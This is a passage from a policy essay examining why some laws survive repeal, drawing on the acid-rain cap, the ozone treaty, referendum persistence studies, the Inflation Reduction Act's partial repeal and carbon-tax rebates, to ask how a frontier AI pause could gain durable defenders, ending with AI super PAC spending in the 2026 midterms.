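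In 2025 the administration also made deep cuts at agencies with far better organised supporters, so a strong constituency might not have saved the bureau either. This makes what happened to the bureau weaker evidence against insulation.

### What made the difference

The table sets out who defended each limit and what remained of it in 2026.

| | Who was restrained | Who defended the limit, and why | Position in 2026 |
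|---|---|---|---|
| **Acid-rain cap, 1990** | Power companies that burned coal | Companies with saved allowances, while these were valuable; environmental groups | Still law, but far above actual emissions; allowances almost worthless |
| **Montreal Protocol, 1987** | Producers and users of CFCs, and later of HFCs | Chemical companies with replacements to sell; member governments; ozone offices that the fund pays for | CFC ban in force; HFC limits tightening, with some US deadlines in doubt |
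| **Dodd-Frank Act, 2010** | Banks and other lenders | CFPB staff and consumer groups; mortgage lenders, for the rules only | Bank rules looser since 2018; CFPB weakened but not abolished |

Companies that sold substitutes for the restricted products were the most useful defenders, because they could gain again each time the limit tightened. Allowance holders mostly wanted the existing limit to continue unchanged. An agency's staff have a strong reason to defend it, but a president who controls the agency can dismiss them or tell them to stop work, and only a court or Congress can intervene. The ozone treaty was the only one of these limits that also had defenders abroad, whom no American president or court could remove.

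A frontier AI pause would not easily create a market for replacements. The CFC ban forced every refrigerator maker to buy a replacement, but during a pause customers could keep using the AI systems they already had. The nearest equivalent would be a pause that ended for any developer that could prove its next system was safe. A company ahead in safety research might then lobby to keep the standard high, since its competitors could not meet it. But it would be defending the standard to get out of the pause, and it would want the regulator to accept its own methods as proof.

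Tradable permits would be easier to copy. A regulator could cap the total computing power that developers use to train AI systems and give each of them a share, which would be worth money only while the cap lasted. Schmalensee and Stavins found that trading sulphur permits did not leave dangerous concentrations of pollution around particular plants. In AI, however, the main danger may come from a single very large training run, and trading would let the richest developer buy enough permits for one. The regulator would therefore also need to limit the size of each run, however many permits a developer held. As training methods improve, developers get more capability from the same computing power, so the cap would have to keep falling. Permit holders would lose something each time and could sue, as the power companies did.

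Defenders outside the agency may be the most promising of the three. If several countries paused together, each would have a reason to object when another resumed. They could adapt the ozone treaty's trade rule by refusing to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out. This might be easier to enforce than the original rule, because far fewer companies can make advanced chips than could make CFCs. But secretly resuming AI development might give a country a military or commercial lead, whereas cheating on the ozone treaty gained it only cheap refrigerant. Members of a joint pause would also have to let one another inspect their data centres, because a training run, unlike CFC emissions, would not show up in air samples.

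## How often are laws undone, and do defenders explain which survive?

Most of the laws described so far are famous, several of them because of how they ended, so we can't tell from them how often an ordinary law survives or whether laws with defenders survive more often than others. To answer those questions, researchers need a large set of laws chosen without regard to how each one turned out. A few have assembled such sets and found that laws usually last, but the largest study found no sign that laws last because they build their own support.

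### Risk per year

In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal domestic spending programs that Congress created between 1971 and 2003. They studied the programs' hazard rate, the chance that a program ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. They found that this chance changes with a program's age and is higher when the parties' strength in Congress has shifted since it created the program.

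A small annual risk of repeal adds up. If the risk is h every year, the chance that a law survives n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. The rates in this table are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Annual risk of repeal | In force after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| **5%** | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| **15%** | 72% | 44% | 20% |

If laws faced a 5 percent risk of being undone each year, about two in five would be gone within a decade. At 15 percent, more than half would be gone after five years.

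Real hazard rates often fall as laws get older. This is only weak evidence that laws gather defenders with age, as policy feedback predicts, because the rate can fall without any law becoming safer. Suppose half the laws in a group face a 15 percent risk of being undone every year and the other half face 1 percent. In the first year, the group loses 8 percent of its laws. By the eleventh year, most of the vulnerable laws are gone and the rate for the remaining laws is about 3.5 percent, although the risk to each of them has not changed.

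Spending programs are also an imperfect guide to a law that limits an industry. Almost every program pays somebody, so at least a few people would miss it. Congress still ends some programs, so having beneficiaries does not guarantee that a program survives.

### When Congress changes its mind

Congress amends laws much more often than it repeals them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why Congress changes some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others in their original form. They argued that it matters whether government was divided when the law passed, with one party holding the White House and the other controlling at least part of Congress, and how far the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. Divided government or disagreement between the chambers probably forces a compromise, and people who disliked parts of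 it may want to reopen the law later.

Amendment is a poor measure of failure, though. Maltzman and Shipan note that later changes can strengthen a law as well as weaken it. Governments have amended the ozone treaty many times, mostly to tighten it. The acid-rain cap stopped constraining emissions although Congress had not amended it. Counting amendments as failures would therefore make the ozone treaty look less durable than the acid-rain cap.

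Outright repeal is easier to interpret. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), the political scientists Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead catalogued 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. They found that repeals cluster when the majority party is united and has recently returned to power after a long time in the minority, as Republicans did after the 1994 election. Laws that a party dislikes build up during its years in the minority.

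Ragusa and Birkhead also modelled how long laws last, using a method epidemiologists use to study how long patients live. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, repeal becomes more likely as voters replace the coalition that passed a law and the views of Congress move to the left or right. It becomes less likely as the House and Senate grow further apart in their views, because both must agree to a repeal. Wilson's hurdles therefore protect old laws, but they protect them least when one united party controls both chambers.

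A list of successful repeals leaves out the attempts that failed, some of which lasted a long time. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted what trade unions could do. Unions were large, well organised and angry, and their allies pushed hard for full repeal in 1949 but lost. They then concentrated on the clause that lets states ban contracts requiring workers to pay a union, and have never removed it. Congress held more than fifty votes on repealing the Affordable Care Act between 2013 and 2016, and the campaign failed in 2017 even though Republicans by then controlled both chambers and the presidency.

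Taft-Hartley survived even though unions stayed organised and kept their access to Congress for decades after 1947. The tax and farm reforms failed under similar conditions. But employers valued Taft-Hartley and were at least as well organised as the unions, so the case fits equally well with the view that a law needs defenders and the view that repeal is hard. The statistical work on Congress does little to separate these views, because it concentrates on legislators and parties rather than on the groups that had come to depend on each law.

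### Eight hundred close votes

Comparing laws that lasted with laws that did not cannot by itself show whether defenders made a difference, because a popular law is likely both to last longer and to attract more groups willing to defend it. Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then finishing a doctorate at Stanford, separated the effect of passing a policy from the effect of its popularity by tracing more than 800 state policies that were the subject of close referendums in the United States since 1900, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023).

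He used a regression discontinuity design, a method for situations in which a small difference in one number produces a large difference in outcome. A measure that wins 50.4 percent of the vote becomes law, and one that wins 49.6 percent does not. Yet measures on either side of the line should on average be about equally popular and face equally strong opponents, because a rainy afternoon could have reversed either result. If the narrow winners are in force much more often than the narrow losers many years later, passing must have made the difference. Freitas-Groff collected measures that finished within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold, which was usually 50 percent, and estimated the gap at the threshold itself:

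Effect after t years = P(in force after t years, if it just passed) − P(in force after t years, if it just failed).

The share of narrow winners in force is at first nearly 100 percentage points higher than the share of narrow losers, since the winners take effect and the losers do not. This gap was still more than 40 points after 20, 40 and 100 years. It would have shrunk towards zero if voters and legislators had steadily brought policy back into line with what people wanted. After 100 years, just under 80 percent of the narrow winners were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of the narrow losers.

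The gap narrowed mainly because measures that failed at first passed later, mostly in the first few decades. They account for nearly two-thirds of the narrowing, since the losers' figure rose by almost 40 points while the winners' fell by a little over 20. Repeal was rare. If the winners' losses had been spread evenly over the century, the annual risk would have been about 0.2 percent, well below the lowest rate in the table above. The true rate of repeal could be somewhat higher, because some policies may have disappeared and then returned. The 100-year figures can only come from votes held before the mid-1920s, when state politics was very different.

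Freitas-Groff tested whether the surviving policies lasted because they were too trivial to repeal. He rated each policy's importance on a five-point scale and used official forecasts of its budget impact. Neither measure predicted how long the effect lasted. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislators often repeal obsolete laws. He found similar results across subjects and for left-wing and right-wing policies. Smaller datasets covering shorter periods showed much the same pattern for Congress, state legislation and foreign referendums.

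Winning may matter more in a close vote than for a measure with comfortable support, which has a better chance of passing later if it fails the first time. When Freitas-Groff simulated policies with more than 55 percent support, the effect after a century was about a quarter smaller, but it had not disappeared.

*The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill and Lang, 2023) applied the same method to local referendums on preserving land. Places where a measure narrowly failed later held about 0.5 more referendums, and passed about 0.28 more, than places where one narrowly passed. Advocates often try again after losing, and more than half of the extra attempts succeed, but most defeats are not reversed this way. Both studies suggest that what happens after a vote depends heavily on whether a fairly small number of people start another campaign.

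Freitas-Groff drew the same lesson from a further calculation. The 40-point effect applies to a measure that is already on the ballot, and accounts for the chance that its supporters will try again if they lose. A successful campaign for a policy that nobody would otherwise pursue has a larger effect, around 60 points. This estimate relies on the strong assumption that passing a measure has the same effect on a first attempt as on a later one.

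### Inattention or defenders?

Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist because their salience falls. Measures tend to reach the ballot when interest in them is unusually high, and interest then drifts back to normal. Supporters of a defeated measure turn to other causes, as do opponents of a successful one. He found no sign that living under a policy changes people's opinion of it, or that a policy gains supporters as it ages. He found only slight signs that a policy led to stronger measures of the same kind or provoked a backlash, so his results give little support to self-undermining feedback either.

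This is a serious challenge to feedback theory, and the proposals that narrowly lost strengthen the challenge. More than 60 percent of them were not in force a century later, and a law that never took effect cannot have created a constituency. If inattention can keep a policy from being enacted for a hundred years, it can presumably also keep one from being repealed.

Feedback theorists can reply that people also adapt to the absence of a law. If voters narrowly reject a limit on billboards, advertisers put up more of them and have more to lose from a later limit. Coate and Morris set out a general theory of this kind in *Policy Persistence*. In their model, the beneficiaries of a policy do things that make it worth more to them, such as investing in a business that depends on it, so they will later pay more to keep it. The policy can then persist even when another series of policies would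 have left some people better off and nobody worse off.

If Coate and Morris are right, a law should withstand attack better ten years after it passed than it did at first, because its beneficiaries have more to lose. If inattention explains its survival, it is safe only until people take an interest in it again. Freitas-Groff's evidence favours inattention. Policies that directly affected more people, or that had drawn more news coverage before the election season began, were less persistent.

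His averages could still hide feedback in a minority of cases. Many of the 800 policies may never have given any organised group much to gain or lose. If so, their survival is weak evidence about laws that did. He also had too few policies of any one kind to tell whether pollution regulation, for example, follows a different pattern. The chemical companies that wanted limits on HFCs and the airlines that built hubs were responding to rules that changed the value of their investments, and an average across a century of state referendums might not reveal such cases.

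Both explanations could therefore be right about different laws. Most laws may last because hardly anyone is trying to remove them, while defenders matter for the few that remain under attack. A researcher could test this by comparing laws that faced equally determined opponents but had different numbers of defenders. None of these studies makes that comparison, which would require data on how contested each law stayed and on who had money or jobs at stake in it.

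Persistence also does not show that a policy is good, because inattention protects bad laws as effectively as useful ones. Zach Freitas-Groff of Stanford IRISS says his findings imply that many policies are out of line with social welfare.

### Would a pause follow the pattern?

A frontier AI pause would probably be less durable than the average policy in Freitas-Groff's data, so its supporters would still have reason to worry about repeal. He found that policies persisted less when they were likely to attract more interest after the vote, and he found suggestive evidence that they also persisted less when their terms were easier to negotiate. A pause would affect a very large number of users and appear constantly in the news. Its terms would also be easy to negotiate, since a capability threshold or a limit on computing power can be raised a little at a time, like a tax rate.

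However, neither finding directly implies a higher risk of repeal. Freitas-Groff measured the gap between winning and losing proposals, which shrinks when winning proposals disappear but also when losing ones eventually pass. He found that proposals that failed in Congress often became law later in a weaker form, and he found something similar for taxes. This suggests that a first defeat for a pause might not be final, and that the eventual law might be weaker than its supporters wanted. It is much weaker evidence about how long a strong pause would last once passed. Continued interest also made a fairly modest difference.

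A bigger reason for doubt is that interest in a pause would probably fall unevenly. Inattention protects a law when its opponents lose interest. The public might well stop thinking about a pause after a year without an accident, but developers would be reminded of it whenever they planned a new model. If only the supporters lost interest, the pause would undergo the decline that Bernstein described, in which a regulator is left alone with the industry it regulates. Paying some group to keep watching would therefore be more useful for a pause than for a typical state law that both sides have forgotten.

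Freitas-Groff's figures also measure only repeal, so they would miss much of the damage, which comes from erosion. He counted a policy as surviving if it, or some version of it, was still in force. By that standard, a pause would survive even if the regulator had raised the cap ten times, and the acid-rain cap and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would both count as successes.

The risk of repeal might also rise as a pause ages. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, the gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build would grow, and so would the profit from lifting the pause. Suppose the annual risk of repeal were 1 percent for seven years and 15 percent for the next three. The pause would have a 93 percent chance of lasting seven years but only a 57 percent chance of lasting ten. These rates are invented, like those in the table, but they show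 how a pause could start quietly, as the farm reform did, and still be at serious risk later.

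## Did building a constituency on purpose work for climate law?

Studies that tracked hundreds of laws could not show whether defenders save a law under determined attack. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 (IRA), the largest climate law in American history, tests this more directly, but it is only one case. Its designers hoped that subsidised factories and power plants would create defenders for the law, including in Republican districts, where companies planned most of the investment. In July 2025 a Republican Congress repealed much of the law, and almost none of the Republicans who had spoken up for the subsidies voted to keep them.

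### Subsidies first, limits later

A carbon tax raises energy bills now in return for a safer climate much later, as the 2035 Initiative's *Rebate schemes haven't fixed the politics of carbon pricing* explains. It therefore tends to create opponents before supporters. The IRA was meant to reverse that order. It imposed few costs and created or expanded 20 tax credits, including for wind farms, battery factories, electric cars and home solar panels. Companies and workers would benefit first and lobby to keep their benefits, and a larger clean energy industry could later support stricter climate policies. Nathan Mariano, in CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate?*, calls these groups "winning coalitions" and says the law's backers created them intentionally.

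Most of the investment was planned for districts represented by Republicans, as the theory required. Mihan and Fankhauser (2025), in *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act*, counted $421 billion of private investment announced by September 2024 that could qualify for the subsidies. These districts were due to receive $327 billion of it, or 78 percent. Politics was only one reason. According to Heatmap's *A New Theory About Why Biden's Big Climate Law Failed*, land and labour were also cheaper in many of these places, and states such as Georgia and Tennessee courted companies aggressively.

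In January 2025, Mihan and Fankhauser scored every House Republican on local investment, the competitiveness of the seat and the member's environmental record. They identified 32 who might oppose a large-scale repeal, and the party had a majority of three at most. They warned that pressure from party leaders could change votes, but still expected a large-scale repeal to be difficult.

### What the 2025 law repealed and what it kept

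The repeal was part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also extended President Trump's 2017 tax cuts and made major changes to Medicaid. The table is based on *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), a two-part report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress.

| Tax credit | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| **New wind and solar plants** | Required them to start construction by July 4, 2026, or produce power by the end of 2027 |
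| **Other new zero-emission plants, including nuclear and geothermal** | Kept the full credit for plants that start construction before 2033 |
| **Existing nuclear plants** | Kept the credit |
| **Carbon capture** | Kept the credit and raised it by about 40 percent for carbon that companies reuse |
| **Clean fuels, including biofuels** | Extended the credit from 2027 to 2029, but cut the maximum for aviation fuel |
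| **Factories making clean energy parts** | Cut the expected cost by about half and added a credit for coal used in steelmaking |
| **Electric vehicles** | Ended the credits after September 2025 |
| **Home solar panels and efficiency** | Ended the credits after 2025 |

Companies kept more of their credits than households, which lost their main ones altogether. In 2023, Congress's tax analysts estimated that repealing the IRA's provisions on electricity and carbon capture would save about $275 billion between 2026 and 2033. In 2025, they estimated that the new law's changes to those provisions would save about $142 billion. The two estimates used different methods, but they suggest that roughly half of the spending survived.

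The credit for new electric cars was a large, direct benefit. About 488,000 people claimed it in 2023, receiving an average of $6,709 each, according to the Congressional Research Service. But people who had already bought a car lost nothing when Congress ended the credit, and many who would have claimed it later did not yet know they would want an electric car. Even continuing payments may not create defenders. Umit (2021), in *Solar Panels and Political Attitudes*, followed households in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, where owners can sell solar power at subsidised rates, and found that installing panels did not meaningfully change their political attitudes.

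The industries that kept their credits had supporters in the governing party. The Washington Examiner's *Final House GOP megabill accelerates clean energy cuts, with relief for nuclear* reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked Congress to protect nuclear power, and House Republicans eased the bill's terms for it. Wright also defended geothermal power, which uses some of the same technology as oil and gas drilling. CFR's *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) notes that both industries had bipartisan support. Nuclear companies, drillers and farmers who grow biofuel crops were organised long before the IRA passed in 2022, so the survival of these credits shows that defenders can help a law, but not that the IRA created those defenders.

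The 2025 law also largely spared projects already under way. Wind and solar farms that had started construction before 2025 could still claim older versions of the credits, which the IRA had extended. As a result, the companies that had already invested the most had less reason to fight for the program's future.

### How the holdouts voted

In March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to the chair of the tax-writing committee defending the credits. In May, 14 of them repeated their support, and a week later the House passed its version of the bill by 215 votes to 214. Inside Climate News' *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA* reports that 13 of the 14 voted yes and the other missed the vote but had intended to vote yes. One of the 13, Buddy Carter of Georgia, represented a district with seven projects linked to the law and 4,462 promised jobs.

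In June, 13 House Republicans asked the Senate to soften the cuts they had just voted for, according to ESG Dive. The Senate relaxed the deadline for wind and solar projects and passed its version by 51 votes to 50. Three Republican senators voted no, Susan Collins, Thom Tillis and Rand Paul, according to pv magazine. The House then approved the Senate's version by 218 to 214, and would have rejected it if two more Republicans had voted no. Axios reported that the only House Republicans to vote no were Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania and Thomas Massie of Kentucky.

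Fitzpatrick was the only one of the 32 potential rebels to vote no on final passage. Mihan and Fankhauser had recorded no clean energy investment in his district and listed him mainly because he had the best environmental voting record of any House Republican. Massie was not on their list.

Local investment may still have influenced what members asked for. Of 38 House Republicans who signed a letter demanding full repeal, only ten had projects in their districts. But most of the 38 also held very safe seats, so we can't tell how much the absence of projects mattered. The members who defended the credits said in June that their efforts had helped prevent a full repeal. This is plausible, though they had an interest in saying so.

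Local factories have swayed votes in Congress in other circumstances. In 2023, twelve House Democrats broke with President Biden and voted to overturn his suspension of new tariffs on some imported solar panels. Mariano found that each solar factory in a Democrat's district made a vote for tariffs more than twice as likely. That vote split the solar industry, because panel makers wanted tariffs and many installers did not. It also concerned a single trade dispute with China, whereas in 2025 a Republican who wanted to save a local battery plant's subsidies had to vote against the president's entire domestic program.

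### Who got the credit

For the strategy to work among voters, people had to notice the projects (Arnold's test of visibility) and connect them with the law (his test of traceability). Gazmararian, Jensen and Tingley (2026), in *Why Biden-era clean energy investment policies had limited political returns*, tested both with three national surveys of 5,026 adults in 2024. They used ZIP codes to match each person to the nearest new project, then compared people in the same state who lived at different distances from one, adjusting for differences such as income and party.

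In all, 27 percent of respondents said they had seen a new clean energy project in their community in the past year. The fifth of people living nearest to projects were about 6 percentage points more likely to say so than the fifth living farthest away, but they were no more likely to hold the Biden administration responsible. This was true of both Democrats and Republicans, and of factories that had already opened. The results rule out an effect larger than about 7 points, but not a small one.

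Governors got the most credit for bringing clean energy investments to their states, at 49 percent, compared with 41 percent for Biden (DeSmith, *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks*). The survey asked who had brought the investments to "your state", which may have favoured governors somewhat.

The researchers also collected public statements about 327 factory projects. Governors had commented on about two-thirds of them and the Biden administration on about half. Republican governors never credited Biden. Companies, which had to work with officials from both parties, most often thanked governors and local officials. In its statements, the administration mentioned the IRA less often than the 2021 infrastructure law, which had passed with votes from both parties.

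In 2023 Gazmararian visited Weirton, West Virginia, where a company was building a battery factory on an old steel mill site. He asked a local politician who was responsible for the project. The politician laughed and named Babydog, the governor's dog, which had its own seat at public ceremonies. Governors had a fair claim to some of the credit, since states offered their own tax breaks and land.

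Gazmararian doubts that more speeches by Biden would have helped. Putting the president's name on a factory in a Republican town might have turned people there against it. A party that shares the credit for a law may win fewer votes but make the law more likely to last, provided someone local explains where the money comes from. He thinks unions and civic groups could have given that explanation, but says there was little organising around the tax credits.

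### What happened at the polls

Several researchers have asked whether voters in places that received investment rewarded the Democrats in 2024. Most used a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in two groups of counties:

Effect = (change in vote share where investment arrived) − (change in similar counties where it did not).

The subtraction removes permanent differences between counties and any national swing, as long as votes in both groups would have moved in parallel without the investment. In *Green Industrial Policy in the Voting Booth*, Miao, Finnegan and Andersson (2026) also weighted the comparison counties to resemble those with investment, and found no consistent reward or punishment in elections for president, Congress or governor. *Big Investments, No Electoral Reward* used matched counties and estimated a Democratic gain of 0.15 percentage points,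 with a margin of error that included zero.

Pike (2025), in *Deindustrialization, Decarbonization and Climate Investment*, also found no general effect. But investment did shift counties 2 to 3 points towards the Democrats if they had suffered from import competition and also had high-emission industries at risk from climate policy. The gains came mainly where factories produced the emissions. Counties that depended on fossil fuels did not shift or moved towards the Republicans. Dividing voters into enough groups will sometimes produce an effect by chance, but Pike had a reason to expect this one and found a similar pattern among individual voters.

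A null result is better than the outcome of some climate policies. Miao and colleagues contrast it with earlier studies in which voters punished governments for major climate reforms. Slow Boring's *The investment-led approach to climate only works if you actually do it* points out that the IRA provoked nothing like the Tea Party, the conservative movement that mobilised against President Obama's health law. In that sense the decision to avoid visible costs succeeded, but the lack of a backlash did not win the law defenders.

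### Two battery plants

In the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up?*, the political scientists Parrish Bergquist and Michael Shepherd report similar null results for the 2024 presidential vote and use interviews to explain them. They studied two electric-vehicle battery plants that Ford was building, one in Marshall, Michigan, and the other, with a Korean partner, in Glendale, Kentucky. The companies promised 1,700 jobs in Michigan and 5,000 in Kentucky, where that meant one job for every 22 people in the plant's county.

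Almost everyone the researchers interviewed thought the jobs were important, but few thought the jobs depended on the federal government. Local leaders had spent years courting manufacturers and gave most of the credit to their states. They also believed the companies had invested too much to pull back. One said the money was already in place and taking away incentives would not change that. They supported subsidies for their own plant but did not become advocates of clean energy subsidies in general. In December 2025, Ford announced that both plants would move away from electric vehicles and that many of the Kentucky workers would lose their jobs.

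In Michigan, opponents of one plant organised before its future workers did. Most of those workers had not been hired, because the plant had not opened, and many did not live nearby. Residents who feared pollution or disliked the look of the site already lived there and could vote. In August 2024, three candidates who attacked the local board's support for the plant defeated the incumbents by wide margins. The only organised workers were construction union members. They came to public meetings, but few of them lived in the area, and they expected to move on to other jobs.

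No such campaign appeared in Kentucky. The state had bought the land about twenty years earlier, and Glendale has no town government, so opponents had no local decision to contest and no official to vote out. Bergquist and Shepherd think this at least partly explains the difference. Two cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that opponents, like defenders, need an opportunity to act.

### Where support did rise

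The most encouraging evidence for the IRA's designers comes from "energy communities", areas with a history of fossil fuel jobs where the law offered larger tax credits. For a project that claimed the investment credit, the bonus raised the subsidy from 30 to 40 percent of its cost. An area could qualify by having enough fossil fuel employment and an unemployment rate at or above the national average. *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions* (Balkir 2026) compared areas that qualified this way with areas that had enough fossil fuel employment but below-average unemployment.

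The larger credits attracted 33 percent more renewable energy capacity, or 11 percent more after excluding projects that companies had already planned. Support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable energy then rose by 5 percentage points relative to the comparison areas. Among Republicans it rose by 10.5 points, from about 50 percent, mostly among those who did not identify strongly with the party. Support rose even though the survey question mentioned that electricity prices might increase a little. Support for limits on carbon emissions or for stricter clean air and water rules did not rise.

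Balkir offers two reasons for the change. Construction wages rose by about 7 percent in the favoured areas, and support rose most among Republicans with family incomes between $20,000 and $60,000. Parents in both parties also became more supportive, perhaps because new projects pay property taxes that fund schools, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. Areas with high unemployment might have changed for reasons unrelated to the bonus, although support in the two groups was almost identical in 2022.

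Here is how the main findings compare.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazmararian and colleagues | People near to and far from projects | Noticing a project | Up about 6 points |
| Gazmararian and colleagues | People near to and far from projects | Crediting Biden | No detectable effect |
| Miao and colleagues | Counties with and without investment | Votes in 2024 | No consistent effect |
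| Pike | Counties under pressure from imports and decarbonisation | Democratic vote | Up 2 to 3 points |
| Balkir | Areas with and without the bonus | Support for renewable energy requirements | Up 5 points |

These results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. Someone can come to like wind farms without crediting Biden, or credit Biden without voting for his party. *Unrequited Love*, a study of the same bonus, estimates that it lowered the Democratic share of the 2024 presidential vote by 0.4 points, so support for renewable energy apparently rose in these areas while support for the party behind the subsidies fell slightly. The findings on attitudes conflict somewhat, since Gazmararian says that people's views of clean energy projects varied little with where the projects were. But he asked people once whether projects benefited their community, whereas Balkir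 tracked support for a particular policy over time.

Balkir's result shows that a law can change people's opinions within two years. But Republicans who tell pollsters that states should require more renewable energy may not ask their representatives to save a tax credit, and the members of Congress who voted on the credits had stronger reasons to follow their party.

### Carbon prices and the rebates people missed

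Australia and Canada instead put a price on carbon and returned much of the money to households, so that most people would gain money or lose little. Australia's price began in July 2012 and lasted two years. Jotzo, of the Australian National University, estimated that it raised household electricity prices by about 10 percent. Emissions from the main electricity market fell 8.2 percent compared with the previous two years, though the carbon price was not the only cause.

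Australians noticed the cost more than the compensation. The Washington Examiner's *Misconceptions helped kill Australian carbon tax* reports that 90 percent of households received compensation, but half the people in one survey said they had not. Most put the cost at 20 Australian dollars a week or more, about twice the government's estimate, and most blamed the tax for higher petrol prices, although it did not apply to petrol. In July 2015, a year after the repeal, only 21 percent of people in the Essential Report poll said the tax had had a big impact on electricity prices. Fear of the tax may have faded after the campaign against it ended, but the surveys used different questions.

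The conservative government elected in 2013 had promised to abolish the tax. The University of Melbourne's *Carbon Tax Repeal Unlikely to Be a Winner for Coalition* argues that the tax probably did not decide that election, and that the Labor government lost more because of its economic record and leadership disputes. The repeal still passed in July 2014, but the government could not persuade the Senate to abolish several green energy initiatives along with the tax (Chan, 2015, *Don't forget the weather in the axing of the carbon tax*). Clive Palmer, whose party held crucial Senate votes, had agreed to support repeal in return for keeping important renewable energy laws (Donald, 2014, *Australian carbon tax repeal fails after surprise vote*). As in the United States, some support for clean energy survived an attack on the wider climate program.

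Canada introduced its carbon tax and rebate program in 2019. According to MoneySense's *What is the Canada Carbon Rebate?*, the government said that eight in ten families got back more than they paid. In *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support*, Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the program's introduction. Many did not know about the rebate or underestimated its size. The researchers found the same in Switzerland, where the rebate arrives as a discount on health insurance. Telling people the true amount raised support only modestly in Switzerland and may have lowered it among Canadian Conservatives. People's beliefs about their rebates depended more on their party than on the amount they received.

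At first Canadians claimed the rebate on their tax returns, which made it easy to miss. The government later paid it four times a year, but in March 2025 the Liberal government, whose party had introduced the consumer carbon charge, still set the charge to zero from April 1 and cancelled future rebates. It did so by regulation, which did not require a vote in Parliament. EY's *Canada is eliminating consumer carbon tax* (2025) explains that the government wanted to focus on carbon pricing for industry instead. The industrial charge fell on large emitters, a much smaller group than the millions of drivers who could see the consumer charge at the pump.

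### Why the defenders did not appear

More time might have produced more organised workers, but probably not much more credit for the IRA. Only 27 months separated its passage from the 2024 election, while Social Security took about fifteen years to become secure. Delay clearly mattered in Michigan, where the plant's workforce did not yet exist. But people living near factories that had already opened were no more likely to credit Biden, and Bergquist and Shepherd point out that their two projects were under way regardless of when the IRA passed. Balkir's results also show that some attitudes changed quickly. More time would help a frontier AI pause less, because preventing a disaster does not open factories or create jobs.

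Weak traceability explains why voters did not reward Democrats, but it explains the repeal less well. Electric car buyers received a federal credit worth thousands of dollars, and Congress still ended it. A pause would have no visible benefit to trace, but people could still blame it for costs it had not caused, as Australians blamed the carbon tax for petrol prices. Publishing estimates of the harm avoided might not help much. Even telling people the exact size of their own rebates had little effect on their views, and any estimate of a prevented AI disaster would be far less certain.

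Partisanship best explains the votes in Congress. Republicans who had asked colleagues to keep the credits voted to cut them once supporting the president required it. Brookings describes a similar pattern among voters after the 2009 economic stimulus, when local spending made Republican areas more Republican and Democratic areas more Democratic. This implies that a pause would be much safer from repeal if both parties helped pass it and it wasn't named after a president or party. But even the party that passed a law may abandon it. Canada's Liberals dropped their carbon charge on consumers, though they kept the one on industry. That is mildly encouraging for a pause, because its direct costs would also fall on companies, though developers would have a strong incentive to make their users feel those costs.

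Lack of organisation is the explanation that supporters of a pause could do most to address. The IRA paid for factories and relied on the resulting jobs to produce political activity. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Harnessing Local Politics to Ensure Lasting Clean Energy Policies* recommends that future laws also help beneficiaries organise, and that advocates support local champions when conflicts arise. That advice is harder to apply to a pause because its beneficiaries don't share a workplace or town. Nuclear and geothermal companies kept their subsidies because they already had organisations and allies in the governing party when the law came under attack. A pause would have a better chance of lasting if its supporters recruited groups with that kind of influence before it passed, instead of expecting the law to create them in time.

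## Which groups could a pause turn into defenders?

Supporters of a frontier AI pause could build on existing political activity. In the US midterm elections of November 2026, rival political committees spent tens of millions of dollars fighting over how strictly to regulate AI, and voters in dozens of places rejected data centres. But the spending concerned regulation in general and the votes were about local data centre construction, so we can't infer from either who would still be defending a pause three years after it passed.

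### What the money bought

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counted $72.3 million of spending by super PACs focused on AI, with $27.9 million from those that want light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want stricter rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported a different tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats.

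The largest industry network, Leading the Future, got $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It entered three competitive races in the general election and lost all three. Its wins were mostly in safe seats, so they are little evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed how safe seats can make a network's record look better. The cryptocurrency industry's main network advertised that it had backed the winners in 86 of 93 races, but it had won only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

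Two groups hostile to the AI industry, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, targeted ten general-election candidates between them, and all ten lost. But most of the ten were Republicans, in an election where Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won both chambers. Public First, a network that wants stronger safeguards, backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, as we would expect if party mattered much more than AI money.

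A primary election removes the effect of party. In June, Public First spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an opponent of regulation. Its super PACs then became more cautious. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October, AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

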